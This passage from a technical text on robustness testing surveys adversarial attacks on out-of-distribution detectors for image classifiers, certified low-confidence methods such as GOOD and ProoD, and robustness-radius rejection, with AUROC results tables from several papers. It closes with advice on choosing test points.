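*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) proposes calculating L by multiplying a limit on the loss's slope by a limit on the network's slope. This overlooks changes in the correct label. Suppose a network always outputs 0, while the correct answer is 0 for inputs below 0.5 and 1 for inputs above it. The network's slope is zero, so the calculated L is zero. If every old input is 0.49 and every new one is 0.51, the formula gives a risk of zero on the new inputs, but the network gets all of them wrong. A valid L must also allow for how quickly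 the correct answer changes, which a tester usually doesn't know.

### Restating the property where no label is correct

A photograph of a chimpanzee belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the margin is undefined and a tester needs a different property. A common choice is that the network's confidence, its highest class probability, stays low throughout a ball around the out-of-distribution input z:

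maxₖ pₖ(x′) ≤ τ for every x′ with ‖x′ − z‖ ≤ ε.

The tester chooses the limit τ. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

Ordinary ReLU networks often violate this property. Far enough along a straight line away from the training data, no more units switch on or off, and the scores change linearly. Suppose one of two classes leads the other by a score of 1, which gives a confidence of 73%. If the lead grows in proportion to distance, it is 10 at ten times the distance, and the confidence is above 99.99%.

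The usual remedy is a detector that scores each input and rejects those that look too unlike the training data. But the detector is also a function of the input, so an attacker can search for inputs it gets wrong. A small change may get an unusual input accepted or an ordinary one rejected.

Researchers usually measure detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random in-distribution input as more familiar than a random out-of-distribution one. AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. An attack can push it below 0.5 by making out-of-distribution inputs score as more familiar than in-distribution ones.

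### Attacks on detectors

*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) found that established detectors failed under very small perturbations. It proposed ALOE, which trains a network on attacked images from both inside and outside the distribution. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues ran PGD directly on the scores of many detectors, including ALOE. They used CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, limited perturbations to ε = 8/255, and averaged the AUROC over eight other datasets.

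| Detector | No attack | Ordinary images attacked | Unusual images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer with a distance score | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| OpenGAN, using a network's internal values | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 |
| ALOE, using the highest class probability | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The detector that performed best without an attack ranked almost every pair wrongly when both kinds of image were attacked. ATD, Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method, trains a detector on attacked images of both kinds and on artificial outliers from a generator.

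They also showed that an earlier evaluation of a detector called OSAD was too favourable because its developers had attacked the classifier instead of the detector. OSAD's AUROC was 0.813 under that attack, but only 0.544 under a direct attack on the detector.

ATD did much worse in a later comparison in *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025), which retrained it with different outliers and attacked both kinds of image. Its AUROC was 0.95 when the unusual images were MNIST digits, but only 0.35 to 0.46 on the other five datasets. The training and the attack both differed from the original study, so the cause of the drop is unclear. The paper's own method, also called HALO, averaged 0.91 without an attack and 0.62 with both kinds of image attacked.

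Many detectors work with a trained classifier without retraining it. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) criticises evaluations of these detectors for neglecting attacks. One such detector, PRO, looks for the classifier's lowest confidence near an input, because confidence tends to fall more easily around unusual inputs (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025). An attacker can respond by raising the classifier's confidence on an unusual image.

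Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, tested this on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Three standard detectors had AUROCs of 0.03 to 0.04, and two versions of PRO had 0.11 and 0.20. The paper's own detector, ROSS, scores 25 noisy copies of the input, takes the median, and adds a bonus when the scores are high and vary little. Its four versions reached 0.51 to 0.59.

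Even the best of these would be a weak safeguard. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, it accepted 82% of the attacked unusual ones. The attack targeted the underlying score rather than ROSS's final score. An attack on the final score was weaker in a test at ε = 4/255, but a better one might still worsen the results.

A guarantee for a detector may cover only one kind of error. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a detector of unusual inputs with a proven limit on false alarms. An attack moved the internal values representing each unusual input towards those of the nearest ordinary input. When the attack moved them three quarters of the way, the average false-alarm rate was 4.5%, slightly lower than without the attack, but the detector caught only 0.4% of unusual inputs, down from 61.5%.

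Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should reject ordinary adversarial examples. The ALOE paper counts images with small perturbations as in-distribution, so the classifier has to handle them. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) replies that some perturbations make an image so unusual that rejecting it is reasonable. A tester must therefore decide whether rejecting a perturbed test image counts as a failure.

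### Guaranteed low confidence

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, train networks to have provably low confidence around unusual images. Their method, GOOD, bounds every unit separately over the ball and uses the results to limit how far any class can lead each of the others. If no class can lead another by more than 0.5, the confidence is at most

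1/(1 + 9e^(−0.5)) ≈ 15%

with ten classes. If the limit is 5, the confidence could be as high as 94%. Training lowers these limits on a large set of outlier images. For one chimpanzee photograph, GOOD guaranteed that no image within 0.01 would get a confidence of 22.7% or more.

The same bounds give a guaranteed AUROC, which assumes the highest possible confidence around every unusual image. An attack gives an upper figure, so the true worst case lies between the two, as with robust accuracy. These are the results for CIFAR-10 classifiers with CIFAR-100 as the unusual images:

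| Training | No attack | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Low confidence on outliers, without bounds | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| GOOD, bounds on 80% of outliers | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| GOOD, bounds on all outliers | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

Bounding all the outliers gives an almost exact worst-case AUROC, but that AUROC is only slightly better than guessing. Telling the two kinds of image apart is easier when they look very different. For a classifier of house numbers, with CIFAR-100 images as the outliers and ε = 0.03, the worst-case AUROC was between 0.973 and 0.977.

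Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that attacks are especially unreliable around unusual inputs. A useful classifier is unlikely to be completely flat around an ordinary image, but around an unusual one, every unit in some layer may be off, which makes the gradient exactly zero. The search then fails for the same reason as in the flat-margin example. Bitterwolf and colleagues used several starting points and adversarial examples from other networks, but still thought their attacks might have overestimated the robustness of some detectors.

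Meinke and colleagues kept the guarantee without restricting the main classifier. Their system, ProoD, adds a small network that estimates the probability q that an input is in-distribution. With K classes, the final probability of a class is

q × (the classifier's probability) + (1 − q)/K.

If a verifier proves that q is at most 0.2 throughout a ball, then with ten classes the confidence there is at most 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 28%, whatever the main classifier outputs. On CIFAR-10, ProoD was 94.99% accurate, about the same as a classifier without guarantees. When the unusual images were house numbers, its AUROC was 0.983 without an attack, and its worst-case AUROC was between 0.533 and 0.541.

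When they tested two earlier defences with stronger attacks, both proved much less robust than their developers had claimed. They also found that no method, including their own, could give a useful guarantee on the share of attacked unusual images that a detector accepts at a fixed threshold. Existing guarantees cover only balls around the unusual images someone collected. They don't cover attacks that make the system reject ordinary images.

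### Rejecting inputs with a small robustness radius

Liu and colleagues propose running a local check on each input as it arrives. They found that correctly classified inputs usually have a larger robustness radius than misclassified or adversarial ones. The system can therefore reject any input for which a verifier cannot prove a radius above some threshold.

They tested this on an MNIST network with 98.62% accuracy, using 100 inputs of each kind. A threshold of 0.01 rejected 3% of correctly classified inputs and 75% of misclassified ones. It also rejected all the adversarial examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack and a decision-based attack. It rejected all the fast gradient sign method examples made at ε = 0.05 and 95% of those made at ε = 0.1.

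Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation tend to stop just past the boundary, where the radius is small. Gradient-sign attacks take a larger step, which can land further inside the wrong region, and an attacker who knows the threshold can aim for such points. On a CIFAR-10 network with 73.66% accuracy, gradient-sign examples had almost the same radii as correctly classified images.

Computing time also limits the method. A complete verifier took 11 seconds per query on a network with only 100 units. An incomplete one took less than a second. Some of the radii it proved were zero, and the rest were 44% to 100% of the exact values. For larger networks, Liu and colleagues used only the incomplete verifier.

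This check does not replace a detector for unusual inputs, because Liu and colleagues considered only inputs that a person could assign to one of the classes. Far from the training data, a ReLU network's margin can keep growing while its slope stays the same, so the robustness radius can grow too. The system may then accept an input that belongs to no class.

### Choosing the points to check around

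A random sample of expected inputs is the best starting point because it lets the tester estimate the average failure rate. The tester can then add more examples of rare but important conditions. Suppose 1% of a camera's pictures are taken at night, and the network fails on 20% of those. A random sample of 10,000 pictures contains about 100 night-time pictures, so the standard error of the measured night-time failure rate is 4 percentage points. With 1,000 night-time pictures, it falls to 1.3 points. To calculate the overall failure rate, the tester must weight the night-time pictures so that they count for only 1% of the total.

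Reporting robustness separately for each class also helps, because an average over all classes would hide differences between them. *GF-Score* (2026) examined 17 CIFAR-10 models and found that "cat" was consistently the most vulnerable class, while "automobile" was the most robust in ten of the models.

Generated inputs can fill some gaps in the test data. *GF-Score* builds on GREAT Score, a 2024 method that uses a generative model to estimate certified robustness over a distribution instead of a fixed set of images. The tester still needs real examples of conditions the generator may have missed.

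The tester should use several out-of-distribution datasets that were not used to train the detector, including some that resemble the ordinary data. When both the ordinary and the out-of-distribution images were attacked, HALO's AUROC was 0.71 for texture images but only 0.49 for CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10. The attack should target the complete system, including the detector's threshold, and some searches should start from unusual inputs that the detector barely rejects.

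Known failures are also useful starting points, but developers often train on them. The tester should therefore keep some kinds of failure out of training, not just some examples of each kind. For KataGo, that could mean training on rings with one inside shape and testing on rings with another. After each repair, someone should search again with an attack adapted to the repaired network and record how long it takes to find a failure.
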